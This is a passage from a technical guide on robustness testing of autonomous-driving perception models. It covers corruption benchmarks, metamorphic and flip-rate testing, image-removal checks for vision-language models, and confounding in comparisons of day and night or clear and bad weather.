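The average over the fifteen disturbances is the mean corruption error. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7% on this measure, so it made about a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet on disturbed images. On clean images, its error rate was 23.9%, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet. When Hendrycks and Dietterich compared how much each network's error rate rose from clean to disturbed images, the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet almost disappeared.

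Michaelis and colleagues carried the fifteen disturbances over to object detection later that year, with Cityscapes as the driving set, and dropped the yardstick network. Their two measures are still the usual ones:

mPC = (1/N_c) × Σ_c [ (1/N_s) × Σ_s P(c,s) ]

rPC = mPC / P(clean)

P(c,s) is the detector's performance, normally its average precision, under disturbance c at strength s. Here there are N_c = 15 disturbances and N_s = 5 strengths, so the mean performance under corruption (mPC) is the unweighted average of 75 scores. The relative performance under corruption (rPC) is mPC divided by the performance on clean images. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness* (2025) uses the same kind of ratio to score segmentation networks on Cityscapes.

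The two measures can rank detectors in opposite orders, for example when detector A scores 50 on clean images and 25 on disturbed ones, while detector B scores 36 and 23.4.

| Detector | Clean | Disturbed (mPC) | Ratio (rPC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 25 | 50% |
| B | 36 | 23.4 | 65% |

Detector A performs better than B on both clean and disturbed images, so on these figures a vehicle would be better off with A in any weather. B is more robust by the ratio, but it keeps a larger share of its clean-image score partly because that score was lower to begin with. The ratio is still worth reporting because it helps developers see whether a better score on disturbed images comes from better performance in general or from a smaller loss.

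Much the same thing happened in the 2019 experiments. Michaelis and colleagues trained one copy of Faster R-CNN on ordinary photographs and another on "stylized" ones, repainted in the textures of random paintings so that the network would rely less on texture. On COCO, a set of everyday photographs, the ordinary copy scored 36.3 on clean images and 18.2 on disturbed ones, a ratio of 50.2%. The stylized copy had a higher ratio, 65.6%, but scored worse in both conditions, with 21.5 and 14.1. On Cityscapes the stylized copy again had the higher ratio (51.5% against 33.4%), but it also scored higher on disturbed images, with 14.7 against 12.2. A reader who saw only the ratios could not have told which copy performed better on disturbed images.

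An average over strengths also hides the shape of the curve. A detector that scores 48, 46, 42, 8 and 6 at the five strengths has a mean of 30, and so does one that scores 34, 32, 30, 28 and 26. The first is clearly better if the vehicle will only meet the three milder strengths, but close to useless if it will meet the other two. Averaging over disturbances could similarly hide a detector's collapse under motion blur among fourteen better scores, so a safety team needs a separate curve for each disturbance.

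### Results on driving systems

Two studies found the same problem in newer detectors, though neither used driving images. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR on COCO, and the accuracy of all four fell steadily as the disturbances became stronger. Becker and colleagues tested YOLOv10 with 59 disturbances of three kinds. Those of the ImageNet-C type, which are meant as stress tests, generally did more damage than distortions from research on picture quality at the same nominal level, as expected. Simulated camera and system faults caused abrupt failures unlike those from the other two kinds, which is a reason to include them in a driving set even though the best-known benchmark leaves them out.

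Lambertenghi and colleagues tested two networks for driving on perturbed images, and let one of them drive in simulation. They collected 38 kinds of perturbation from the literature and kept 32, discarding, for instance, rotations that turn the road upside down. SegFormer, a segmentation network, labelled the pixels of images from a computer-generated street drive. DAVE-2, a small network that outputs steering and throttle commands directly from the camera image, drove on ten roads in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car, with a separately trained copy for each simulator. The researchers tested each perturbation at five strengths on every road, which gave 50 runs per simulator. A run failed if the car left its lane or took longer than 200 seconds.

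The table gives a selection of their results. Segmentation scores are the IoU between predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes.

| Disturbance | Segmentation, mean over strengths | Segmentation, worst strength | Successful runs, Udacity | Successful runs, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | – | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 0.21 | 96% | 100% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 0.29 | 54% | 90% |
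| Snow | 0.64 | 0.56 | 30% | 96% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 0.65 | 90% | 52% |
| False colour | 0.50 | 0.34 | 24% | 82% |
| Zigzag lines | 0.66 | 0.65 | 100% | 100% |

How much harm a disturbance does depends on the network and its task. Impulse noise was among the most damaging for segmentation but hardly affected the driving, while snow barely changed the segmentation score but ended 35 of the 50 runs in Udacity. Even the two copies of DAVE-2 differed in which disturbances were hard for them. A team therefore can't take a list of "important" disturbances from someone else's network and skip the rest.

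Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that all the disturbances expose failures, but their own figures don't fully support this. Zigzag lines caused no failed runs in either simulator and left segmentation performance unchanged, although the car in Udacity steered less steadily. The segmentation results also come from a single virtual drive, whose neighbouring frames resemble one another, so small differences between disturbances in the segmentation column deserve little weight.

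In the driving runs, unlike in a test on still images, a wrong steering command changes the next camera image, so errors can build up or cancel out. However, the program had to perturb each frame within 33 milliseconds to keep up with the simulator, and one kind of blur was left out of the study because it took 96 milliseconds.

### Several disturbances at once

Real driving conditions can combine several disturbances. An image taken from a car in fog at dusk can have haze, noise and motion blur, and a detector might work with each alone but fail with all three together. The number of combinations to test grows quickly. Three disturbances, each either absent or at one of five strengths, give 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations, and a fourth raises the number to 1,296.

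*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) measures accuracy on only 91 of the 216 combinations, those with at most two disturbances. One of these has no disturbance, 15 have one and 75 have two. It then trains a random forest, a standard statistical model made of many decision trees, to estimate accuracy on the 125 combinations with all three.

If disturbances acted independently, no such model would be necessary. Accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% under three disturbances would multiply to 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% under all three. Arif and colleagues give this rule as a starting point, with a statistical test for whether it holds, but the random forest does not depend on it. The rule works only for networks that are almost perfect on clean images. Their driving detector has a clean accuracy of 82.2%, so for two disturbances with no effect the rule would predict 0.822 × 0.822, or about 68%.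 Multiplying the clean accuracy by the share of it that survives each disturbance avoids this error.

They tried the tool on four image tasks and one language task. Two of the image tasks concern driving, one using YOLOv11 on 1,000 urban scenes and the other a classifier for German traffic signs. The overall error of the predictions stayed below 7%, with 60–80% fewer runs of the network. This figure makes the predictions look slightly more accurate than they were, because it includes combinations that the tool had measured. Where all three disturbances were at level 3 or above, every value was a prediction, and the largest error on any task was about 11 percentage points. Errors were larger and more variable for traffic signs than for urban scenes.

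For a safety team, the tool is better at finding harmful combinations than at confirming that a combination is safe. An error of 11 points is tolerable when choosing which of 125 combinations to run in full, but not when checking a requirement that allows a loss of 5 points. The urban test combined shifts, enlargement, contrast and brightness, so it gives no direct evidence about fog with motion blur. Arif and colleagues advise measuring some three-way combinations when disturbances may interact in ways that tests of pairs would miss.

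### Random and worst-case disturbances

All the scores so far describe disturbances that take no account of the network. An attacker does take account of it, and looks for the particular change that makes it fail. Hendrycks and Dietterich put the difference into two formulas:

Average case: E_c [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

Worst case: min over δ, with ‖δ‖ < b, of P( f(x + δ) = y )

Here x is an image, y its correct label and f the network. In the first formula, c is a disturbance drawn from a collection, and E_c is the average over that collection. In the second, δ is a change chosen to reduce this particular network's performance the most, and b limits the size of δ.

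Good average performance on randomly perturbed images puts no useful limit on how badly a network can do in the worst case. Suppose one in a trillion noise patterns of a given strength would make a detector miss a pedestrian. A test with 10,000 random patterns has about one chance in a hundred million of including such a pattern, so the detector will almost certainly get a perfect score. Someone who searches systematically could still find one. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes ?* (2019) cites proofs that networks can withstand random noise and remain vulnerable to deliberate attacks.

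The two kinds of robustness are still related. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence against attacks made a network noticeably steadier under ordinary disturbances, even though attackers had already learned to get around it. A developer can thus gain one kind of robustness without the other. A good worst-case result also doesn't guarantee a good average-case result, since the limit b is usually small and fog changes an image far more than b allows.

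Willers and colleagues group noise, weather, shifts and deliberate patterns under brittleness. They single out patches because an attacker can put one in the street without breaking into the vehicle's electronics, which makes such attacks easier to repeat on many vehicles. The grouping makes sense for describing the weakness, but a test needs to separate attacks from the rest, as *RESBev* does by listing them apart from fog, snow and camera faults. A claim about attacks has to state an attacker model: what the attacker knows about the network, what the attacker may change and by how much, and what counts as success. For example, a claim limited to printed patterns below a certain size on roadside surfaces does not cover an attacker who can alter the camera signal. Even with an attacker model stated, failing to find a successful attack shows only that the methods tried did not succeed.

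"Worst case" sometimes has a weaker meaning in this literature. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) reports each network's lowest score among the fifteen standard disturbances. This score is useful and harder to inflate than the mean, but none of the fifteen disturbances was designed to make the network fail.

### Artificial disturbances and real weather

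Agnihotri and colleagues mainly asked whether networks that cope with artificial disturbances also cope with real weather. They took segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes and tested them on disturbed Cityscapes images and on ACDC, a set of real street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Across the networks, the mean score under the fifteen disturbances had a correlation of 0.759 with the score on ACDC, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation and 0 is none. They conclude that artificial disturbances are a reliable stand-in for real ones.

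Their results for single conditions are less reassuring.

| Artificial disturbance | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all fifteen | All ACDC conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

A straight-line fit accounts for about 75% of the differences between networks for snow, 12% for fog and 7% for night (the squares of the correlations). Artificial frost, a semi-transparent picture of ice laid over the image, predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. One likely reason is that real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, while the standard fog disturbance is a cloud pattern that does not vary with distance. For night, a change in overall brightness does not reproduce the way headlights and street lamps light some parts of the scene and leave others black.

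Even the high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because they compare absolute scores, and a network that is better in general will tend to do better on both sets, whether or not it is less brittle. They also reflect the order of the networks, not the size of the loss. If every network lost 10 points in artificial snow and 30 in real snow, the correlation would be perfect, but the test with artificial snow would underestimate the loss by 20 points. The study used only level 3 of the five strengths, so the relation at other strengths is unknown. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same positive finding, but it makes the same comparison of disturbed Cityscapes images with ACDC, so it is not independent confirmation.

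Another way to look for a connection is to make a network more robust to artificial disturbances and see whether it improves in real weather. Michaelis and colleagues did this with BDD100k, a large set of American driving videos. Training on ordinary and stylized images together raised Faster R-CNN's score in snow from 23.6 to 24.2 and at night from 21.5 to 22.5. These gains support a connection, but they are small compared with the rise from 12.2 to 17.2 on disturbed Cityscapes images. The results of training on stylized images alone suggest more clearly that robustness to artificial disturbances may not carry over to real conditions. This training had raised the ratio of disturbed to clean performance by 13 to 18 percentage points on all three artificial benchmarks, but the ratio of night to day performance fell slightly, from 71.7% to 70.0%. The rain results are weak evidence either way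 because many images labelled "rainy" show only a wet road.

Lambertenghi and colleagues report much larger gains. After further training on disturbed images, SegFormer's score rose from 0.365 to 0.520 in fog and from 0.385 to 0.650 in rain. The fog and rain were also simulated, so the experiment shows transfer from one kind of artificial image to another. The further training also used a new virtual drive, and the score in clear weather rose too, from 0.663 to 0.718. Without a comparison network trained on undisturbed images from the same drive, we cannot tell how much of the gain came from the disturbances.

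On this evidence, artificial disturbances are good enough for rejecting a weak network early and deciding what to investigate next. They can't replace recordings of real fog or darkness for claims about those conditions, which are among the ones in which a driver would most want the network to work.

### What a measured drop supports

Testing brittleness with a perturbation set supports a narrow claim about the perturbation's effect. From the fog results above, for example, a tester may write that artificial fog with a visibility of about 150 metres lowers Faster R-CNN's average precision from 36.4 to 18.7 on the Cityscapes validation images. The statement should also name the software and its settings, since "fog, level 3" may mean something else in another package.

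Using the same images with and without the perturbation also makes the estimate of the loss more precise. Suppose a detector finds 950 of 1,000 pedestrians in sharp images and 920 in blurred versions of them. It misses 40 that it found before and finds 10 that it had missed, so recall falls by 3 percentage points. The standard error is √(40 + 10 − 30²/1,000) / 1,000, or about 0.7 points, so the loss is very probably between 1.6 and 4.4 points, which is within a limit of 5 points. With two separate groups of 1,000 pedestrians and the same recalls, the standard error would be about 1.1 points and the upper end of the range would be 5.2 points, above the limit. The calculation treats pedestrians as independent, so the range would need to be wider for a crowd filmed over many frames.

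The claim covers only the disturbances and strengths in the test set. If a detector passes at five strengths of blur and its performance changes smoothly across them, it will probably pass at the strengths in between, but its performance could still collapse just past the strongest blur tested. The mean over fifteen disturbances is not a failure rate for the road, because it gives frosted glass the same weight as fog. Calculating that rate would require knowing how often the vehicle meets each disturbance and at what strength. A drop in recall also does not show whether the network's confidence falls with it, so confidence has to be measured separately.

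## Checking that harmless changes leave predictions unchanged

A perturbation test compares each output with a label that someone has already drawn. But test vehicles record far more images than people can label, and some situations have no single right output, since a vehicle can pass a parked van safely at several distances. A tester can instead compare two outputs with each other, such as those for the same pedestrian in a red coat and in a blue one. If the outputs disagree, the tester has found an error without needing a label.

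### Relations between outputs

Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, explain it with a program that should compute sines. A tester who does not know the sine of 1.3 cannot check the program's answer directly. But sin(x) = sin(x + 2π) for every x, so the program should return the same number for 1.3 and for 1.3 + 2π. Such a rule is a metamorphic relation. It consists of an input relation, which states how the second input differs from the first, and an output relation, which states how the two outputs should then compare:

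If x₁ and x₂ satisfy the input relation, f(x₁) and f(x₂) must satisfy the output relation.

For a camera network f, x₁ is an image and x₂ is usually an edited copy. How f(x₁) and f(x₂) should relate depends on how the edit affects the evidence in the image.

| Edit | Expected effect on the output | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Give a parked car another colour | None | Same class, same box |
| Mirror the image left to right | A known change | Same class, box in the mirrored position |
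| Erase a pedestrian | The evidence is gone | No report of that pedestrian, everything else as before |

In an image 1,920 pixels wide, for example, a box that spans 300 to 340 pixels from the left edge should span 1,580 to 1,620 after mirroring. In *TigAug*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write the first two relations as m(τ(i)) = m(i) and m(τ(i)) = τ(m(i)), where m is the detector, i the image and τ the edit.

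Many relations hold only under certain conditions. Mirroring reverses the lettering on a stop sign and turns a "keep left" arrow into "keep right", so it is a better test for pedestrians than for signs. *AUTOMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used language models to turn German and Californian traffic rules into relations. Under one relation, a vehicle should slow down after the tester adds a 50 km/h sign. An expert objected that a vehicle already driving below 50 km/h has no reason to slow down. The tool therefore tries to match each relation to recordings in which it applies.

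Some relations are doubtful. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise*, Zhang, Towey and colleagues (2025) had experts score five relations that GPT-4 had proposed for automated parking. The experts gave them an average of 3.4 out of 5 for correctness. Under one of these relations, a vehicle should park in the same position in snow as in clear weather, but a careful driver might not do so. Testers therefore have to check a relation before they count a violation against the network.

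### The flip rate

The usual measure for an invariance set is the flip rate:

Flip rate = pairs in which the output changes / all pairs

Suppose each of 1,000 image pairs shows the same car in two colours. The detector finds the car in 900 of the first images and in 900 of the second.

| | Found in second image | Missed in second image |
|---|---|---|
| Found in first image | 850 | 50 |
| Missed in first image | 50 | 50 |

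Recall is 90% for both colours, so comparing averages shows no effect. But the output changed in 100 pairs, a flip rate of 10%.

Even without labels, the flips give a minimum number of errors. Each flipped pair contains at least one wrong output, so 100 flips mean at least 100 errors among 2,000 outputs, or 5%. The true error rate in this example is 10%, because the detector also missed the car both times in 50 other pairs, and a consistency test cannot detect those 100 errors.

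A flip rate should be reported with an accuracy figure, because a detector that never reports anything has a flip rate of zero. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (De Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of driving in a simple highway simulator. A policy that always slowed down, without any camera, crashed in 3.1% of episodes, while a scripted controller that knew the true positions of other cars crashed in 37.5%. The scripted controller was a weak baseline, but the result shows that a policy can be perfectly stable and score well without using any visual input.

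The tester also has to define what counts as a changed prediction. With a confidence cut-off of 0.5, a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the prediction, although the confidence has barely moved. Bounding boxes nearly always shift by a pixel or two, so a sensible rule might be to treat two outputs as matching if they have the same class and their boxes overlap with an IoU of at least 0.5.

Some models change their answers even when the image stays the same. De Curtò and colleagues sent each image twice to several vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. One of them, Kimi-K3, repeated its driving decision on only 21% of identical images. When they replaced the road with a blank image, its decision changed in 77% of cases. This is not evidence of strong reliance on the camera, because the decision changed in 79% of cases when the image stayed the same. An ordinary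 detector normally gives the same output for the same image, but running each image twice is an easy way to check.

### Neighbouring frames as pairs

Video supplies pairs of nearly identical images without any editing. A parked car looks almost the same in two frames a tenth of a second apart, so a detector that reports it, misses it and then reports it again has probably made an error. Engineers call this flicker. Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, attribute flicker in traffic-sign recognition to motion blur, brief occlusion, sudden changes of light and small shifts in the detected box.

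Flicker matters because later parts of the driving system rarely use detections from a single frame. A tracker links detections over time to estimate an object's direction and speed. Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which predicts the next position of the object's box and corrects the prediction when a new detection arrives. Without a new detection, the prediction becomes less certain. After too many misses the tracker drops the object, and if the detector then finds it again, the tracker may treat it as a new object with no known speed. If the object is a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, re-estimating their speed could delay braking.

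*Albireo* (Taherin, Cano and colleagues, 2026) measured how much brief misses lower detection accuracy on 200 dashcam clips. When the detector lost an established object for a few frames, the system filled in a predicted box. This raised average precision at an IoU of 0.5 from 0.572–0.578 to 0.617. Boxes for objects that had really disappeared would have been false alarms and lowered the score, so many of the misses must have been errors. All the versions compared skipped the detector on some frames to save energy, so the gain might be smaller for a detector that runs on every frame.

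Mishra and colleagues smoothed traffic sign labels by taking a vote over the last five classifications and making a settled label hard to change. This raised accuracy by 10.58 percentage points over classifying each frame separately. Smoothing can also turn a flickering error into a stable one, so testers should measure flicker before and after smoothing. Existing sign recognisers lost 20 to 30 points of mAP when Mishra and colleagues tested them on a benchmark's source videos instead of its still images. Flicker probably explains only part of this drop, since video also contains small and blurred signs that people may leave out when they select stills.

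The flip rate alone is a poor guide to how badly missed detections will affect a tracker. Suppose a pedestrian is visible for 100 frames and the detector misses 10 of them. Ten isolated misses produce 20 changes among the 99 neighbouring pairs, a flip rate of 20%. One gap of ten frames produces only two changes, or 2%, but at ten frames per second the pedestrian goes undetected for a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres. *Following the Flow* (2026), a paper on detecting small objects with cameras that record changes in brightness, uses two measures that distinguish these cases: the average length of an unbroken run of detections and the longest run of misses, both as a share of the time the object is present. These are about 8% and 1% for the isolated misses, and 45% and 10% for the single gap.

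Neighbouring video frames only approximate a harmless change, because the correct prediction can differ between them, as when a cyclist rides behind a van. *Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation* (2025), which studies networks that predict which parts of the surrounding space are occupied, counts changes separately for static and moving objects. A wall that disappears from the predictions for one frame is stronger evidence of a fault than a cyclist who does.

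### Twelve edits to traffic lights

Lu and colleagues applied metamorphic relations to traffic-light detection. They trained four detectors (YOLOv5, YOLOX, Faster R-CNN and SSD) on each of two public data sets, LISA with 36,265 images and Bosch with 10,300. They edited the test images in twelve ways. Seven edits imitated weather or camera faults and should have left the output unchanged. The other five altered the lights, for example by swapping red and green or turning an upright light on its side, and should have changed the output in a known way.

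| Edits | Average loss of mAP | Most damaging edit |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | 42.6% | Fog (50.3%) |
| Camera | 41.8% | Motion blur (63.5%) |
| Traffic lights | 36.5% | Rotation (63.9%) |

Over all twelve edits, mAP fell by 39.8% on average. These are relative losses: YOLOv5 on LISA, for instance, went from 0.615 to 0.422.

Lu and colleagues state their relations for pairs of outputs but score them with mAP over a whole test set. Flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right can cancel out in such a score, so the results measure lost accuracy but not the flip rate. The weather and camera edits are in effect a perturbation set, with each edit applied at one strength.

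The edits to the lights add more, but they test for gaps in the training data as well as brittleness. A detector that has seen mostly upright lights may fail on a horizontal one because the object is unfamiliar. The retraining results also suggest such a gap. After Lu and colleagues added a fifth of the edited training images, mAP on the edited test images rose by 67.5% on average, with the largest gain for rotation, while results on the original images hardly changed. The retrained detectors may also have learned to recognise traces of the editing software, so the gain on real horizontal lights could be smaller.

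### Taking the image away

Developers increasingly use vision-language models to describe a scene, answer questions about it or propose a manoeuvre. Such a model can give a plausible answer from the question alone, so an answer that stays the same however the image changes may mean that the model is ignoring the image. Testers can check for this by removing the image and asking the same question.

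In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) built DriveBench, a benchmark with 20,498 questions and answers. They tested twelve models on clean images, images with fifteen kinds of corruption, and black images. The table shows some of their results on multiple-choice questions about what other road users are doing. Each question had three options, so guessing would score about 33%.

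| Model | Accuracy with image | Accuracy without image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

All five models scored about the same when given images, but only the last two needed the images to reach their scores. The questions include the camera and the object's position in the image, so a model can guess how the object is moving without using the image itself. LLaVA-1.5 answered "going ahead" whatever the image showed. People scored 93.3% on the clean images, so the images did contain the answers.

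*MIRAGE* (2026) turns this comparison into a score by dividing accuracy without images by accuracy with them. It reports that leading models keep roughly 70–80% of their accuracy on general benchmarks when the images are removed. On the questions above, GPT-4o scores 1.01 and the larger Qwen2-VL scores 0.39. The score does not correct for guessing. A model with 60% accuracy with images would score 0.56 if it only guessed without them. A model can also give different answers with and without images but have the same accuracy, as in the example of the two car colours, so testers should compare the answers question by question as well.

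Training partly explains the problem. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) points out that images are never missing or mismatched in training data. A model that guesses the likely answer from the question can do almost as well in training as one that uses the image.

The models in DriveBench date from 2023 and 2024, but newer ones raise similar doubts. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models under glare, fog, motion blur and lens occlusion. Qwen3.5-9B scored between 53.8% and 56.4% on questions from French driving-theory tests, whether or not the images were damaged. On questions about objects in street scenes, glare cut its accuracy from 42.1% to 29.5%, so it evidently uses the image for those. Its stable score on the theory questions could mean that it is robust or that it relies on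 general driving knowledge, and only a run without images could show which. *EgoDyn-Bench* (2026) includes such runs, along with still images and shuffled frames, and finds that models largely ignore the video when they judge the car's own motion.

A model can pass the removal test even when its decisions hardly depend on where the other cars are. De Curtò and colleagues showed 144 overhead views of a simulated highway to MiniCPM-V-4.5, which answered "slow" to 142 of them. It answered "stop" to every blank image, every image of random noise and every prompt without an image, so it could tell a road from no road.

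Two models that did respond to distance failed when the scene was mirrored left to right. Mirroring should have swapped decisions to steer left with decisions to steer right, but Qwen2.5-VL-72B made the swap in none of 50 cases and Cosmos3 in none of 13. A conventional program that measured distances from the same images made it every time, so the images contained the necessary information.

### Removing one object

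Erasing a single object tests whether the network uses the evidence that matters. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) studied models that write an explanation and then output a path for the vehicle. In 425 cases across three models, they erased the object that the model had given as its reason. The new explanations correctly stopped citing the erased object, but the path did not always follow the new explanation. In one case, the text changed from nudging right to nudging left while the path stayed about the same. They found such cases by inspection and give no rate for them.

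In a simulator, a tester can remove an object without editing a photograph. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model from Nvidia, on rendered scenes with and without a stationary obstacle in the lane. When the obstacle was present, 58.1% of the planned paths ran into it. Yet a simple classifier could detect almost perfectly whether the obstacle was there from the model's internal representation of the image. On real recordings, removing the vehicle's speed history changed the planned forward motion about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did.

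The failure persisted when the model could replan as it drove. In 24 simulated scenes, a car ahead stopped and only braking could prevent a collision. The vehicle hit the car in 13 of these scenes and in none of the matching scenes where the car kept moving. An invariance set cannot expose this weakness, because a plan that does not depend on the obstacle is very stable. The test needs pairs of scenes in which the output should change.

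### Whether the edited image still fits its label

Like a strong perturbation, an edit can hide the object that the label describes, as happened in the traffic-light study. Human reviewers judged an average of 27.9% of the edited LISA images unnatural across the twelve edits. In many of the rejected snow and fog images, even people could not see the lights. The detectors lost less accuracy once Lu and colleagues removed the unnatural images, so the average loss of 39.8% partly reflects impossible tasks.

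Generated video adds further problems. Liang and colleagues used one program to insert an object or change the weather in a recorded image, and another to generate a short clip from the result. Automatic checks accepted only 40.74% of the German cases and 47.90% of the Californian ones, and rejected the rest mostly because the intended change was not visible. Fifteen licensed drivers rated 118 of the accepted cases for realism on a scale from 1 to 5. The mean rating was 3.61, and agreement between raters was low (kappa 0.27, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The full output was probably less realistic, since the drivers rated only cases that had passed the checks.

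The drivers also judged whether the vehicle's predicted motion was reasonable. They agreed with the tool in 66.2% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance given how often each reported a violation. The drivers disagreed with roughly a third of the violations that the tool reported. In one of these, the vehicle kept its speed after snow was added, which the drivers considered safe. The violations that such a tool reports are cases to inspect, and their count is far too rough to serve as a failure rate.

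A clip's realism doesn't determine whether its label is correct. One driver called a clip unrealistic because pedestrians rarely appear on that kind of road, but a network should still detect a pedestrian there. In another clip, the program that inserted pedestrians also deleted some trees. The pedestrian labels were still correct, but the original and edited clips now differed in two ways, and either difference might have changed the network's output. A useful control is to run the same software without the intended change, for instance by repainting a red car red, and count how many predictions change from editing alone.

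Erasing an object requires particular care, because leftover shadows and reflections can reveal that it was there. Manalu and colleagues had five people rate three removal tools and chose the one that also erases these traces, which averaged 4.61 out of 5 against 3.65 and 3.40 for the others. They still rejected some of its edits, for example when the red glare of a removed car's taillights remained on the road. Automatic quality scores are a poor substitute for this inspection. *PROVE* (2026) shows that common consistency measures for edited video average over the whole frame and so miss errors in the small region where the object used to be. Deliberately replacing or dropping frames even raised the scores slightly.

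A practical limit for edits that are supposed to be harmless is whether people can still recognise the object. In DriveBench, people's scores on questions about the vehicle's own behaviour fell from 69.5 on clean images to 54.1 on corrupted ones, so some of the corrupted images no longer showed what a person needed to answer. A tester can show each edited image to several people who have not seen the original, and keep the pair only if most of them still identify the object. The rejected images can be used to test how a network handles missing evidence, with a confident report of a light that is not visible counted as an error.

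### What a violation proves

If the relation is valid and the edit is sound, one violation proves, without a label, that the network gave at least one wrong output. A person still has to look at the pair to see which output was wrong. The flip rate supports a claim about how the named change affects predictions on those images, but not about how often the network fails on the road.

Finding no flips supports a much weaker conclusion. If 300 independently chosen pairs produce none, the true flip rate among pairs of that kind is below 1% with 95% statistical confidence. The result does not extend to other changes, and the network may be wrong about both images in any number of pairs. For example, a detector that misses wheelchair users whether their coats are red or blue produces no flips when the coat color changes.

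Testers need labels to find these stable errors, but labeling a sample is enough. In the example of the 1,000 cars, the output stayed the same in 900 pairs, and in 50 of those the detector missed the car both times. A tester who labels a random 200 of the 900 pairs can expect to find about 11 of these double misses.

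## Measuring the effect of one changed condition

A tester can edit a photograph to turn a red coat blue without changing anything else. Turning day into night is much harder, because headlights, street lamps and the camera's exposure all change together. For conditions like this, the tester needs a controlled-shift set. The tester then compares separate photographs, so a difference in recall may have causes other than the condition being tested.

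### A drop that darkness did not cause

Suppose a detector finds 90% of large pedestrians and 60% of small ones, both by day and by night. The team recorded its day images in a narrow shopping street and its night images on a wide avenue, where people are farther from the camera and so look smaller.

| | Large pedestrians | Found | Small pedestrians | Found | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
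| Day | 700 | 630 | 300 | 180 | 0.81 |
| Night | 400 | 360 | 600 | 360 | 0.72 |

Recall falls by 9 percentage points, although darkness has no effect on this detector. Size is a confounder because it affects recall and differs between the two groups. In the earlier haze example, the same kind of imbalance hid a real loss.

One remedy is to stratify, which means calculating recall separately for each size and weighting both conditions by the same mix of sizes. With the day mix, night recall is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81, and the drop disappears.

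The other remedy is to match night pedestrians with day pedestrians of the same size. The two sets yield 400 large pairs and 300 small pairs. Recall among these pairs is (360 + 180) / 700, or 0.77, in both conditions. Matching discards 600 of the 2,000 pedestrians, but it works better with many attributes to control. Five attributes with four levels each would divide the pedestrians into 1,024 strata, most of them nearly empty.

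A recent weather study shows how easily a comparison can be confounded. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC's fog, rain, snow and night images. The detectors lost between 50% and 63% of their mean average precision at night. The clear test images also come from BDD100K, so the camera, the streets and the mix of vehicles change along with the weather, although Mahin and colleagues write that their design isolates the loss caused by the environment.

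The results for one detector, YOLO11m, show how much the mix matters.

| Object | Average precision, clear day | Average precision, night | Relative loss | Objects in night set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 83.1 | 65.2 | 22% | 2,000 |
| Person | 63.9 | 41.8 | 35% | 829 |
| Bus | 62.3 | 13.9 | 78% | 57 |
| Truck | 63.4 | 5.7 | 91% | 22 |
| Mean of the four | 68.2 | 31.7 | 54% | – |

The mean gives 22 trucks as much weight as 2,000 cars. YOLO11m found five of those trucks, which is consistent with a true recall between about 10% and 43%. For cars and people alone, the mean loss is 27%, half the headline figure.

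Faster R-CNN, trained only on clear-weather images, scored 60.0 in fog and 55.9 in clear weather. Fog is unlikely to help a detector, so the foggy images must have been easier in some other way. The study's formula counts any improvement as a drop of zero, so the higher score in fog doesn't appear in its table of drops.

### Three designs

A team can reduce confounding by driving the same route in both conditions, matching existing images, or changing one setting in a simulator.

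| Design | What stays the same | What may still differ | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same route twice | Streets, buildings, signs | Traffic, pedestrians, speed, season | Waiting for the right weather, repeat drives, new labels |
| Matched existing images | Attributes that someone has recorded | Every unrecorded attribute | Labels for the attributes, discarded images |
| Simulation | Everything except the chosen setting, if the same scene is rendered again | The simulated condition may not resemble the real one | Building the scenes and checking them against real data |

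### Driving the same route twice

ACDC uses the same-route design. Its makers drove each route in both bad and normal conditions, and used GPS positions to find images of the same place. According to the data set's paper, *ACDC* (2021), each of the 4,006 images of fog, night, rain or snow has a counterpart taken in normal conditions. Labels are available for 1,503 of these counterparts, so a tester can score a network on both images in those pairs.

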